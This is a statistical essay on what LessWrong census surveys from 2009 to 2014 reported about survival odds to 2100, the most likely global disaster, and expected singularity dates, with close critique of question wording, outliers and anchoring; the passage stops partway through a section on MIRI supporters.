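# What rationalist community surveys have said about existential risk and the date of the singularity, 2009 to 2026

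## What the surveys asked and how to read the answers

The LessWrong census, a recurring survey of readers of the online forum LessWrong, has collected opinions on existential risk and the singularity since 2009. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and the singularity is a point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world abruptly. Both are among the oldest concerns of the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong's readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about human reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. It succeeded Overcoming Bias, a blog on which he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main authors.

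The LessWrong census surveyed whoever chose to respond. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote on the site as Yvain, ran the early rounds by posting a link to the form. He received 166 responses in 2009 and 1,090 in 2011, many from people who had never posted on the forum. *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016) asked readers to tell friends who had drifted to related sites. Nobody knows how many people saw these invitations, so the response rate can't be calculated.

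Who responds affects the results, because devoted and casual readers disagree. In a comment on Alexander's post *2011 Survey Results*, a reader who reanalysed 822 of the responses reported that people with closer ties to the site thought a catastrophe more likely and the singularity nearer. The averages can therefore shift when a survey attracts more newcomers, even if nobody has changed their mind.

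### The wording

Three questions carry most of the record.

The survival question asks for a probability. The 2011 results list it as "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", and respondents typed in a percentage.

The disaster question asked respondents to pick the one disaster they thought "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". The 2011 results list eight named disasters: engineered pandemics, natural pandemics, unfriendly AI (the census's term for a powerful AI whose goals lead it to harm humanity), nuclear war, ecological collapse, economic or political collapse, asteroids and nanotechnology.

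The singularity question asks for a year. In 2011 the wording was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?", and respondents were to choose the year that gave "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after that year". The instructions also included "If you don't think a Singularity will ever happen, leave blank", which makes the answers much harder to interpret.

### Survival, catastrophe and extinction

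Answers to the survival question are probabilities of survival, but most discussion of existential risk uses the probability of catastrophe. A survival answer of 80%, the median in both 2009 and 2011, means a 20% chance of catastrophe. Converting the answers also swaps the upper and lower quartiles. The 2011 quartiles for survival were 50%, 80% and 90%, so the quartiles for catastrophe were 10%, 20% and 50%.

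Some respondents may themselves have read the question backwards. One of them pointed out in 2011 that the form labelled the item "p(xrisk)", the probability of existential risk, although it asked for the probability of escaping one. If one person in twenty read only the label and typed 20 where they meant 80, the mean would fall by three points, while the median would hardly change.

Decimals caused similar errors. Some people typed .5 to mean 50%, and at least one typed 0.5 to mean half of one percent. Alexander said he couldn't tell whether .01 meant 1% or .01%. On the survival question, .8 almost certainly means 80%, but a spreadsheet that expects percentages reads it as 0.8%. If one person in twenty answers that way, the mean drops by four points. The 2011 mean for survival was 67.6%, well below the median of 80%. Real pessimists probably account for most of that gap, since a quarter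 of respondents gave 50% or less, but such errors also lower the mean, so the median is safer for comparing one census with the next.

A disaster could meet the census's threshold without causing extinction. In 2011 the world had about seven billion people, so a disaster that just met the threshold would have left some 700 million alive, roughly the world's population in the early eighteenth century. The threshold also differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. If humanity lost 95% of its people and recovered over a few centuries, that would meet the census's threshold but not Bostrom's definition. His definition would, however, include a case where few people died but humanity got stuck for good, say under a regime that nobody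 could ever remove, which the census's threshold would exclude.

People give lower probabilities when the threshold for disaster is higher, as the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows. It brought together specialists in fields related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, as tastylive's *Fight Club* explains. The specialists' 20% is therefore not equivalent to the census's 20%, which was for a disaster that kills at least nine times as large a share of humanity. The specialists' figure for that worse disaster presumably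 lies somewhere between 6% and 20%, which would make LessWrong's readers more pessimistic than the specialists, though the two sets of answers are eleven years apart.

The deadline also stays fixed at 2100, so each later survey covers a shorter period. Someone who in 2009 saw a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 91 years, was implying a risk of about 0.25% a year. If that yearly risk never changes, the chance of catastrophe before 2100 falls to about 17% by 2026, when 74 years remain. A median survival estimate that stays at 80% throughout is therefore a sign of slightly growing worry, while the shorter period alone can explain a rise of two or three points.

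### Votes are not probabilities

The disaster question records only each person's first choice. A respondent who gives pandemics a 7% chance of killing nine-tenths of humanity and AI a 6% chance would choose pandemics. If a hundred respondents all held those beliefs, pandemics would get 100% of the vote and AI would get none. If each of them then raised their estimate for AI to 8%, AI would get 100%. The vote can therefore change a lot after a small shift in opinion, and not at all after a large shift that leaves everyone's first choice the same.

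A single vote is weak evidence of how likely the voter thinks each disaster is. If someone puts the total chance of catastrophe at 20% and divides it among the eight disasters without overlap, their top choice can get anywhere from 2.5%, which is an even split, to the full 20%. Someone who votes for AI may therefore give it only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, while someone who votes for nuclear war at 10.5% may give AI 9.5%. The second person is far more worried about AI, but only the first is counted as a vote for it.

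The ranking also depends on how the survey divides the options. In 2011 engineered pandemics got 194 votes, unfriendly AI 180 and natural pandemics 89. If eight people had switched from engineered pandemics to AI, AI would have come first. Counted together, the two kinds of pandemic had 283 votes, 26% of all respondents, well ahead of AI.

A single pandemic option would have drawn even more than that combined 26%. Everyone who voted for one kind of pandemic would still have voted for pandemics as a whole, and so would some people who voted for something else. For example, someone who gives 4% to engineered pandemics, 4% to natural ones and 6% to AI would vote for AI on the census's list, but if the list had one entry for pandemics, they would vote for that, at 8%. Adding up the published votes misses these people. Any ranking of disasters from the census therefore depends on its categories,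 and a survey with different categories may get a different top answer from the same beliefs.

The vote can be misread in two other ways. The 2011 form asked which disaster was most likely, but one reader took the 16.5% for AI as the share who found it the most worrisome risk. A person can think nuclear war twice as probable as an AI disaster and still worry more about AI, because it seems more final or less under control. The second mistake is to overlook the question's 2100 deadline. Somebody who expects no superhuman machine until 2200 has no reason to vote for AI, however dangerous they think it will be when it comes.

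### What a singularity year means

"An even chance of falling before or after that year" has two readings, and they give different dates.

On the conditional reading, the respondent assumes that a singularity will happen and gives the median date. On the unconditional reading, the respondent gives the year by which a singularity is as likely as not to have happened, allowing for the chance that it never happens. Suppose *p* is the chance that a singularity ever happens, and *F(t)* is the chance that it has happened by year *t*, given that it happens at all. The conditional answer is the year where *F(t)* = 50%. The unconditional answer is the year where *p* × *F(t)* = 50%, or *F(t)* = 50% / *p*. For a respondent who puts *p* at 60%, the unconditional answer is the year where *F(t)* reaches about 83%, which is far into the tail of the conditional distribution.

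The difference in years can be very large. Someone answering in 2011 might think that, if a singularity comes, there is a 50% chance it comes before 2080 (the median answer in the 2011 census), with half of the remaining probability in the next 69 years, and so on.

| Chance that it ever happens | Share of the conditional distribution that must have passed | Unconditional even-odds year |
|---|---|---|
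| 100% | 50% | 2080 |
| 90% | 56% | 2092 |
| 75% | 67% | 2120 |
| 60% | 83% | 2189 |
| 51% | 98% | 2402 |
| 50% or less | not reachable | none |

The conditional answer is 2080 in every row. If the distribution had a thinner tail, the values in the last column would be closer together, but their order would be the same and the bottom row would still be empty.

Respondents read the question differently. One explained in 2011 that they had kept adding years until the total chance reached 50%. Another thought a singularity less likely than not, and gave 2350 as the date conditional on one happening. A third put the overall chance slightly under 50% and didn't know how to answer, because no year satisfied the question and leaving it blank seemed to claim far more certainty than they had. Their answers or blanks all went into the same column. A later version of the form explicitly asked for the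 conditional date. That reading gives an earlier date for anyone with real doubt that a singularity will ever come, so the change in wording alone could account for some of any movement between the first censuses and the later ones.

Blank answers also distort the median, because it then covers only people willing to name a date, who lean towards the enthusiasts. A small poll of AI experts by the market-research firm Emerj shows the size of the effect because it let people answer "never": 45% expected the singularity before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060, and 21% thought it unlikely ever to occur. Counting the 21% as later than any date puts the median after 2060. Leaving them out, as the census's instruction does, puts 45 of the remaining 79 before 2060, and the median moves there too. The number of such people in the census is unknown, since a blank might come from a confident sceptic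 or from someone who was tired of the form. In the 2011 reanalysis, people with closer ties to the site were more likely to give a year, and their years were earlier.

### Singularity, AGI and HLMI

The form let respondents decide what "singularity" meant. Around 2013, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* traced the phrase to the novelist Vernor Vinge and described the idea its versions shared, that machines of greater than human intelligence appear and people today can't predict what follows. LessWrong had at least two versions. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Hanson expected a sudden jump in the economy's growth rate, most likely once people can run copies of human minds on computers. When Alexander asked in 2009 which version people favoured, 85 of the 114 who had an opinion sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson, so about a quarter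 of them may have been dating a different event from the rest.

Polls of AI researchers mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than the singularity. AGI is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. HLMI is a similar milestone, but its definition varies between polls. Neither definition requires abrupt change in the world, so a person can consistently expect AGI in 2050 and a singularity in 2080, or no singularity at all. A census median thirty years later than an expert median therefore doesn't prove that LessWrong's readers were more cautious than the experts.

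HLMI dates are hard to compare even with one another. *some survey results*, a post by the research group AI Impacts on its poll of machine learning researchers, says that the group changed the definition of HLMI between rounds, partly because it feared that people had taken the earlier one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The post also reports that asking about a list of occupations and then about all occupations, instead of asking about HLMI directly, produced much later dates.

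Expert polls also differ from the census in form. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a table of such polls, has separate columns for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. These answers show how unsure each person is. The census collected one year per person, so its quartiles (2050, 2080 and 2150 in 2011) measure how much people disagreed with one another. The quartiles would be the same whether each person was nearly certain of their date or had almost no idea.

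### Why the mean fails for dates

Years have no fixed range, unlike probabilities, which run from 0 to 100, and a few respondents took advantage of that. A reader who later worked with the raw answers had to remove entries such as 30, 1800 and 2147483647, the largest number a common computer format can hold. Adding that last entry to a thousand sensible answers moves the mean more than two million years into the future, but it affects the median no more than any other late date would.

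In the best-known case, the first census, Alexander reported a mean singularity year of AD 9,899 and blamed one person who had answered 100,000. That answer can't fully explain the mean. The median was mid-2067, and if the other answers averaged about that, one answer of 100,000 among *N* would raise the mean by roughly 98,000/*N* years. The reported mean was some 7,800 years above the median, so *N* would have to be about 12 or 13. But 114 people in that census had a view on which version of the singularity was right, and probably a similar number gave a date. With 114 answers, the outlier would bring the mean to only about AD 2,900.

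So either several other people entered huge years, or there is a mistake somewhere. One guess is that a zero was lost. A single answer of 1,000,000 would give a mean of 9,899 if about 127 people replied, which is believable for a survey of 166. Alexander released the spreadsheet, so anyone can check it for other huge answers before repeating the explanation.

The same weakness affects a test that Alexander ran in 2011. Some readers complained that the survival and disaster questions, which mention 2100, came before the singularity question and might pull answers towards that year, a bias called anchoring. After 104 responses he changed the order, then used a t-test to compare the dates given before and after the change, and found no significant difference. But a t-test compares means, and he had just called the mean of these answers useless because some were very high. Unless he trimmed the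 extreme dates first, which he doesn't mention, a few of them could have hidden an anchoring effect of ten or twenty years. Comparing the medians would have been a better check. The test therefore gives little reason to think that the order of the questions made no difference.

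## The first two censuses, 2009 and 2011

### The 2009 census

The 166 people who answered the first census had been reading Yudkowsky and Hanson for 13.6 months on average. That is longer than LessWrong had existed, so many must have come from Overcoming Bias. Their median age was 25, and 160 of them were men.

Their mean answer to the survival question was 73.1% and the median was 80%. Answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points. One reader complained that too many people had given probabilities of 99% or more without good information, especially on aliens and existential risk.

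The median estimate for the singularity was mid-2067. Of the 114 people who had an opinion on what the singularity would look like, 85 (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. The two had argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias, and their book collects the posts. They disagreed mainly about how fast an AI would take off and whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought one could, in a sudden leap the debaters called "foom", while Hanson expected many teams to share and copy each other's advances.

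That 74.6% leaves out the 52 people who gave no opinion. Yudkowsky's supporters were 51% of all respondents, and respondents had on average read slightly more of his posts than of Hanson's. Yudkowsky's version makes a single badly designed AI far more dangerous, since nothing of similar strength would exist to stop it. Alexander didn't report whether Yudkowsky's supporters gave lower odds of survival than Hanson's.

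The 2009 survey seems to have included an early version of the disaster question. One respondent's answers puzzled a reader of the raw data because they named an asteroid strike as the most severe existential risk yet gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. Alexander never published a tally, so the published votes start in 2011. He said he had left out a few questions because he couldn't work out how to analyse them.

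### The 2011 census

The second census had 1,090 respondents, more than six times as many as the first. The median for survival was again 80%, with quartiles of 50% and 90%, and the mean was 67.6%. The median singularity year was 2080, with quartiles of 2050 and 2150.

Most of the averages had moved by only one or two points since 2009. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander took this as a sign that the census reflected general rationalist opinion and not just the views of whoever happened to reply. The survival mean was an exception, having dropped 5.5 points.

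Data-entry errors probably explain most of that drop. A reader found in the published answers that 52 of the 874 people who had answered any probability question, about 6%, had typed decimals instead of percentages. The reader suggested multiplying the means by 1.06, which raises the survival mean to about 71.7%. That is within a point and a half of the 2009 figure, and with only 166 respondents, the 2009 mean could easily be off by two points by chance. If some people also typed decimals in 2009, the true gap is somewhat larger. But the median was the same in both years, so there's little reason to think that LessWrong's readers had become more pessimistic.

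The median singularity date moved more, from 2067 to 2080, and Alexander remarked that it had "gotten later". That may also be chance, because the middle half of the 2011 answers spanned a hundred years, and if the 2009 answers were spread as widely, the median of a hundred or so of them could easily be off by ten years. The new readers matter too, because people with weaker ties to the site gave later dates. Neither census tracked individuals, so a later median doesn't show that anyone had pushed back their own date. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* reports that attendees at a 2011 conference gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, which is earlier than both census medians.

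The 2011 vote on the disaster question went as follows:

| Disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100 | Votes | Share of all 1,090 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% |
| Ecological collapse | 145 | 13.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% |
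| Asteroid | 46 | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% |

The original post gives 12.3% for ecological collapse, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%. Alexander probably copied the percentage from the next item on his list, economic or political collapse, which did get 12.3%. The eight disasters got 985 votes in total. The other 105 people, almost a tenth, either skipped the question or gave an answer that the post doesn't list.

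LessWrong's readers in 2011 did not agree on which disaster was most likely to kill nearly everyone. Every disaster got less than a fifth of the vote, and only 60 votes separated first place from fifth.

One of the correlations in the 2011 post may be backwards. Alexander wrote that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and that he had found the same thing in 2009. But in 2009 he had reported that people who thought aliens likely were more optimistic about reaching 2100, and suggested this was because an empty universe might mean that something kills off civilisations. The probable cause of the discrepancy is the misleading "p(xrisk)" label on the 2011 survival question, which makes high numbers look like pessimism. If so, the two censuses' results on aliens agree, and the 2011 post's other correlations with high existential risk, such as belief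 in global warming, also need to be reversed.

### The pull of 2100

Readers raised the worry about anchoring as soon as the 2011 form went online. In the thread that announced it, *2011 less wrong census survey*, one reader pointed out that the form mentioned 2100 before it asked for a singularity date. Another read this comment just before filling in the form and felt sure that LessWrong members wouldn't be influenced, but then thought of 2100, tried to get rid of it by thinking of 2090, 2110 and 1776, and entered 2100 anyway. A third gave a far earlier date than they had expected to, based on their own previous comments.

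Alexander reordered the questions after 104 responses, and his t-test found no significant difference between the dates given before and after. He added that the trend was "in the wrong direction". Apart from the trouble with comparing means, it isn't obvious what the right direction would be. An anchor of 2100 pulls answers towards itself from both sides. Someone who would have said 2060 might say 2075, while someone who would have said 2400 might say 2250. These shifts move the average in opposite directions, so strong anchoring could leave it about where it was. Anchoring should bunch the answers around 2100, so it would have been better to compare how many people answered close to 2100 before and after the reordering.

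The people who answered after the change weren't a clean comparison group either. The complaint about 2100 was in the same thread as the link to the form, so anyone who read the comments first had already seen the number. For this reason, one commenter told everybody to take the survey before reading further.

Alexander had announced the change so that anyone with the data could check its effect. But when he published the data, he sorted the rows by age to hide when each person had responded, and removed the answers of 160 people who wanted them kept private. As a result, outsiders could no longer tell the first 104 responses from the rest.

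A reader who graphed the published dates found a cluster at 2100 and attributed it to anchoring. That may be right, but people also like round numbers, and 2100 is the roundest year within a century of the survey. Another reader thought 2100 was the natural choice for people who meant "after I'm dead". The graph can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would have required showing some respondents the singularity question without any mention of 2100, which one reader suggested for future surveys.

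### Devoted and casual readers

A reader with the username Unnamed did the analysis mentioned earlier, which covered the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question and had used percentages. He measured how attached people were to LessWrong in three ways: their karma (the points that users give each other's posts and comments), how long they had been in the community, and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. He put these measures on a common scale, averaged them into one score, and checked whether it was related to people's other answers.

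People with higher scores gave lower odds of survival, were more willing to name a singularity date, and were more likely to choose unfriendly AI on the disaster question. Their singularity dates were also earlier after Unnamed reduced the extreme answers.

All these differences were significant at the 1% level, but Unnamed gave only their direction, not their size. With 822 people, a correlation of 0.09 is enough to reach that level, yet it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers. So the most devoted readers may have been much more worried than the casual ones, or only slightly more.

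The analysis can't show that reading LessWrong makes people more worried about AI. People who already worry about AI have more reason to stay on the site and read hundreds of essays, and people who find the idea silly probably drift away. Both would leave the veterans more worried than the newcomers.

The difference between veterans and newcomers also affects how to interpret the stable averages. One reader was worried that the answers had barely changed since 2009, because this seemed to mean the community wasn't getting better at finding the truth. Another replied that a growing site always has many newcomers. If people take a few years to absorb the community's views and the site keeps growing at the same rate, the share who have absorbed them stays the same even though each person's views are changing.

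The census gives little reason to trust the devoted readers' forecasts about existential risk more than other respondents'. It had only one question with a known answer, the year Newton published his *Principia* (1687), and respondents also gave their confidence in their guess. Unnamed found that the devoted readers' guesses were slightly closer, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and their confidence matched their accuracy no better than other respondents' did.

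He also found that people's answers about humanity's survival were uncorrelated with their answers about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The census asked for the chance that an average person frozen today would be successfully revived. A catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of humanity would probably prevent this, so people who expect one should give cryonics lower odds. Some respondents said in the comments that they had taken catastrophe into account, but most seem to have answered each question on its own. Their survival answers may have been quick impressions that had little to do with what else they expected from the future.

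### Why so few readers chose AI

Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and had written much of LessWrong's early material, so some readers were surprised that only 16.5% of respondents had picked unfriendly AI. One commenter on *2011 Survey Results* said this didn't look very good for the institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. The commenter suggested that the issue might be too hard for most people to grasp, that the institute might have explained it badly, or that the crowd might be right.

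Someone answered that a vote of 83.5% for AI would have looked bad too, because people would have called it groupthink. This is fair, since no result could support the argument if people took a low vote as evidence that it was weak and a high vote as evidence of groupthink. A third reader had expected LessWrong to exaggerate the danger from AI, given why the site existed, and said that the result had reduced this suspicion without removing it. The suspicion isn't unreasonable, since the most attached readers were also the most likely to choose AI. But the same pattern would appear if those readers had read good arguments and been convinced by them.

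Many respondents had come to LessWrong for other reasons. Yudkowsky's fan fiction about scientific thinking, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, had led 196 of the 1,090 to the site, and only 43 respondents worked in AI. Eighty-nine had never looked at the Sequences, and another 234 had only glanced at them. Even the committed readers weren't all followers of Yudkowsky. One person who had assumed that nearly everyone agreed with him on the important things was shocked by the results. In response, that person received a list of well-known contributors who disagreed with Yudkowsky, several of them about AI.

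Readers who knew the arguments could also have good reasons to vote for something else. One considered unfriendly AI a serious risk but noted that it depended on a breakthrough nobody could date, while an engineered pandemic might be possible quite soon. Others mentioned the 2100 deadline, including the reader who had dated the singularity to 2350.

The deadline can explain only part of the result, because half of those who gave a singularity date put it at 2080 or earlier. If, say, 800 of the 1,090 gave a date, at least 400 of them expected the singularity by 2080. Even if all 180 votes for AI came from this group, more than half of the group voted for another disaster. Most people who expected a singularity by 2080 apparently thought that another disaster was more likely to come first, or that the singularity would go well.

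Respondents could vote for another disaster and still care about AI. Several readers argued that a friendly AI, one whose goals are good for humanity, might be the best protection against the other disasters. A sceptic challenged one of them to describe a world where a friendly AI was powerful enough to save us but an unfriendly one wasn't dangerous enough to kill us. Someone replied with a world in which other disasters are certain to kill us by 2100 unless a friendly AI prevents them. In that world AI isn't the most likely disaster, but building it safely is the most important thing anyone can do. Another reader objected that a friendly AI might take fifty years to build, while some of the other dangers could strike within ten or twenty, so somebody had to work on those directly. The disaster question couldn't measure this disagreement about what to do first.

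### A singularity within one's lifetime

Critics of singularity predictions often say that people predict a date just early enough that they would live to see it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped technology would make them immortal tended to expect this shortly before the end of their expected lifespans. If the pattern is real, such dates are better evidence of people's hopes than of technology's progress.

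One reader thought that the 2011 census counted against the law. The median respondent was 25 and could expect to live about fifty more years, until around 2061. The median singularity date was 2080, nineteen years later. Respondents may have been counting on medicine to keep them alive, but half of those who estimated the chance that someone then living would reach the age of 1,000 put it at 10% or less. The reader concluded that either respondents were optimistic about smaller gains in lifespan or the law "may not be such a law".

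Others replied that fifty years was too few. White, college-educated people with good incomes live longer than average, and they made up a large part of the readership. A commenter aged 43 had recently calculated a personal life expectancy of 92. Medicine might also improve over the coming decades, though the first reader answered that life expectancy at 65 had risen by only about six years over the twentieth century.

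The most important objection was about what the law claims. Kelly's version concerns the latest date that still falls within the forecaster's lifetime, and people who hope to see the singularity probably have a long life in mind rather than an average one. A reader suggested 95 as an age that plenty of people reach. A respondent who was 25 in 2011 would turn 95 around 2081, very close to the median date for the singularity. The median is nineteen years too late for an average lifetime but fits a 95-year one almost perfectly, so it can't settle the argument. The 2009 median of 2067 doesn't settle it either, because it falls about eight years after the average death of someone who was 25 at the time and well before their 95th birthday.

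The full range of dates counts a bit more against the law. At least a quarter of those who named a year chose 2150 or later, when a 25-year-old from 2011 would be at least 164. Wishful thinking about living to see the singularity can't explain those answers, unless these people also expected radical life extension. But a quarter chose 2050 or earlier, when the same person would be 64 at most. Those dates would suit someone hoping to live to see the singularity, but someone who simply thought AI was progressing fast could also have chosen them.

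The proper test is to compare each respondent's date with their age. If everyone put the singularity just before their own death, 50-year-olds would give dates about 25 years earlier than 25-year-olds. If age made no difference, that would be evidence against the law, at least among LessWrong's readers. One commenter asked whether age was related to the expected date, but Alexander's write-up gives no figure for this. Anyone could calculate it from the published file, which lists ages and dates side by side. The result might not be very reliable, because 95% of the respondents were under 45 and the comparison would depend on a few dozen older people.

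## The annual censuses of 2012, 2013 and 2014

Alexander ran the census every year from 2012 to 2014. It drew 1,195 responses in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. A blogger called Ozy did much of the statistical work in 2013 and 2014.

The census was open for 23 days in 2012, 40 in 2013 and 27 in 2014. The 2013 census already had 1,506 responses after 23 days, 26% more than the year before, so the longer run doesn't explain its growth. In 2014 about ten responses a day were still arriving near the end. Alexander's post *2014 Survey Results* estimates that thirteen more days at that rate would have brought the total level with 2013. LessWrong's readership, or at least the number of readers who took the survey, had stopped growing.

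Many active members never answered the 2012 census. Only about 600 respondents had ever posted or commented, while a contributor counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments. Some of those accounts were inactive, but Alexander also knew people deeply involved in the community who hadn't heard of the census until he told them. One used the chat channel more than the site, and another mostly went to meetups.

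Turnover was high as well. In 2012, 458 people said they had taken an earlier census and 559 said they hadn't. Alexander guessed that about 300 of his respondents were new to the site, and that another 400 had been on it in 2011 but hadn't taken that year's census. About three-quarters of those who had written for the site's main section were returning respondents, compared with a quarter of those who only read. In 2013, 40% of respondents said they had also answered the year before. By 2014, most respondents had taken a previous census (757, compared with 598 who hadn't).

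### Steady odds of survival

The median answer to the survival question was 80% in all three years, as it had been in 2009 and 2011. The means were 71.1%, 72.9% and 72.1%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The quartiles were 55% and 90% in 2012 and 2014, and slightly higher in 2013, at 60% and 95%. The shorter time left until 2100 would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about a percentage point since 2009, too little for these surveys to detect.

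Two of Alexander's questions gave readers a reason to distrust their own probabilities. In 2012 he asked what year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born and how confident respondents were in their guesses. People who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time, a result he called "atrocious". In 2013 he asked for the population of Europe, and people who were about 50% sure were right 15% of the time.

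But a single hard question can make almost anyone look overconfident. The 2014 census had ten calibration questions, and a reader who analysed 1,141 sets of answers found that people expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40. That is mild overconfidence, and Alexander's harsher verdict rested on questions that were unusually easy to get wrong. The 2014 result doesn't show that respondents' forecasts for 2100 were any good, because knowing how well you remember school facts is a different skill.

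### The vote on disasters

Engineered pandemics came first every year. The shares below are those that Alexander published, as a percentage of all respondents.

| Disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 272 (23.0%) | 374 (22.8%) | 310 (20.6%) |
| Environmental collapse | 171 (14.5%) | 251 (15.3%) | 218 (14.5%) |
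| Unfriendly AI | 160 (13.5%) | 233 (14.2%) | 244 (16.2%) |
| Nuclear war | 155 (13.1%) | 210 (12.8%) | 239 (15.8%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 137 (11.6%) | 175 (10.7%) | 151 (10.0%) |
| Natural pandemic | 99 (8.4%) | 145 (8.8%) | 113 (7.5%) |
| Nanotechnology | 49 (4.1%) | 57 (3.5%) | 47 (3.1%) |
| Asteroid | 43 (3.6%) | 65 (3.9%) | 64 (4.3%) |

Eight or nine percent of respondents each year skipped the question or wrote in something else. The write-ins in 2014 included Tumblr and friendly AI.

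The votes from 2012 to 2014 give no good evidence that LessWrong's readers were becoming more convinced that unfriendly AI was the most likely disaster. AI rose steadily over those years, from third place to second, but it had received 16.5% in 2011, so by 2014 it had only recovered what it lost in 2012. Among people who chose a listed disaster, the pattern was the same, with AI receiving 18.3% in 2011, 14.7% in 2012, 15.4% in 2013 and 17.6% in 2014. Two unrelated samples of this size would differ by as much as the 2012 and 2014 figures about one time in twenty by chance.

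Nuclear war's share rose three points in 2014, the largest one-year change of any risk. Russia annexed Crimea that spring, and the crisis may have made respondents think more about nuclear weapons. The census also ran during the West African Ebola epidemic, but the combined share of the two kinds of pandemic fell from 31.7% to 28.1%, perhaps because Ebola seemed unlikely to kill nine-tenths of humanity.

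### The receding singularity

Alexander's posts report singularity dates from the 2011 and 2013 surveys but not from the 2012 survey. The 2012 survey included the question, and the answers are in the public data file.

In 2013 the mean singularity year was about 167 billion, because some respondents had entered long strings of nines. Two answers of a hundred trillion among the 1,195 given would produce almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation. Alexander and Ozy deleted every answer that had more than four digits or was in the past, which lowered the mean to 2150 but moved the median only from 2090 to 2089. The 2014 census had 1,177 answers and a median of 2090. The quartiles were 2060 and 2150 in both years.

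| Census | Median singularity year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | 58 |
| 2011 | 2080 | 69 |
| 2013 | 2089 | 76 |
| 2014 | 2090 | 76 |

The median date for the singularity moved from 2080 in the 2011 survey to 2090 in the 2014 survey. That put it 76 years away in 2014, rather than the 66 years that would have remained if the median had stayed at 2080. The later date is harder to explain by respondents' hopes of living to see the singularity, because their median age in 2014 was 26, and someone that age would be 102 in 2090.

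Chance doesn't explain the change after 2011 very well. With around a thousand answers as spread out as these, chance would typically shift the median by three or four years between censuses, but the median moved by nine or ten. However, people favour round years, so the median tends to stay the same and then jump. It could have gone from 2080 to 2090 because a few percent of respondents moved from one side of the 2080s to the other. The later quartile stayed at 2150 throughout.

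People with weaker ties to the site gave later dates in 2011, so an influx of new readers could explain the move from 2067 to 2080. This explanation fits the years after 2011 less well, because respondents became more experienced. Only 166 people took the 2009 census, so at most 15% of the 2011 respondents could have taken it, whereas half of the 2014 respondents had taken a previous census. The share who had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences also rose, from 38.5% in 2011 to about 44% in 2014. If the 2011 pattern had held, these changes should have led to earlier dates.

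The newcomers may have changed, however. In 2012, 22.4% of respondents had followed the community since its days on Overcoming Bias. By 2014 that share had fallen to 14%, while the share who had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story had grown to a quarter. Someone who came for the fiction could read much of the Sequences without sharing the older readers' expectations about AI.

The wording of the question also changed. From 2012, respondents were explicitly asked for the date assuming that a singularity occurs. That date is earlier for anyone who had previously allowed for the chance that one never comes, so such people's timelines would actually have lengthened by more than ten years.

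But the new wording may also have brought in doubters. People who thought a singularity less likely than not might previously have left the question blank. They could now give a year, probably a late one. Suppose 1,000 people answer with the 2011 median and quartiles, and 100 doubters then join them, all with dates after 2100. The median moves to the old 55th percentile, roughly ten years later, although nobody has changed their mind.

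The number of answers is only a weak check on this. The share of respondents who gave a date rose from 73% in 2013 to 78% in 2014, but the median hardly moved. A comparison with 2011 would be more useful, but Alexander's post for that year doesn't include the number of people who gave a date.

Individual readers may have pushed their dates back, and the returning respondents' answers would help show whether they did. If the half who had taken an earlier census still had a median of 2080, the other half would need a median of roughly 2100 to produce the overall median of 2090. If the returning half had a median of 2090, at least some of them had probably changed their minds. The 2014 data file records each person's date and whether they had taken an earlier census, so the comparison would take a few minutes, but neither Alexander nor Ozy reported it. Without that comparison, the new wording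 and the changing readership are enough to account for the later dates.

### Did supporters of MIRI expect fewer catastrophes?

Respondents to the 2014 census gave the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, an average rating of 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating for its effectiveness, meaning how likely it was to succeed or do good work, was 3.23.

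Alexander and Ozy then found that the same people tended to approve of MIRI, accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and think that cryonics might work, and they called this an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. They were puzzled that belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with most of the cluster, including support for MIRI's mission (-0.174) and donations (-0.132) to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. This seemed to mean that people who supported MIRI's mission or donated were less inclined to expect a catastrophe.

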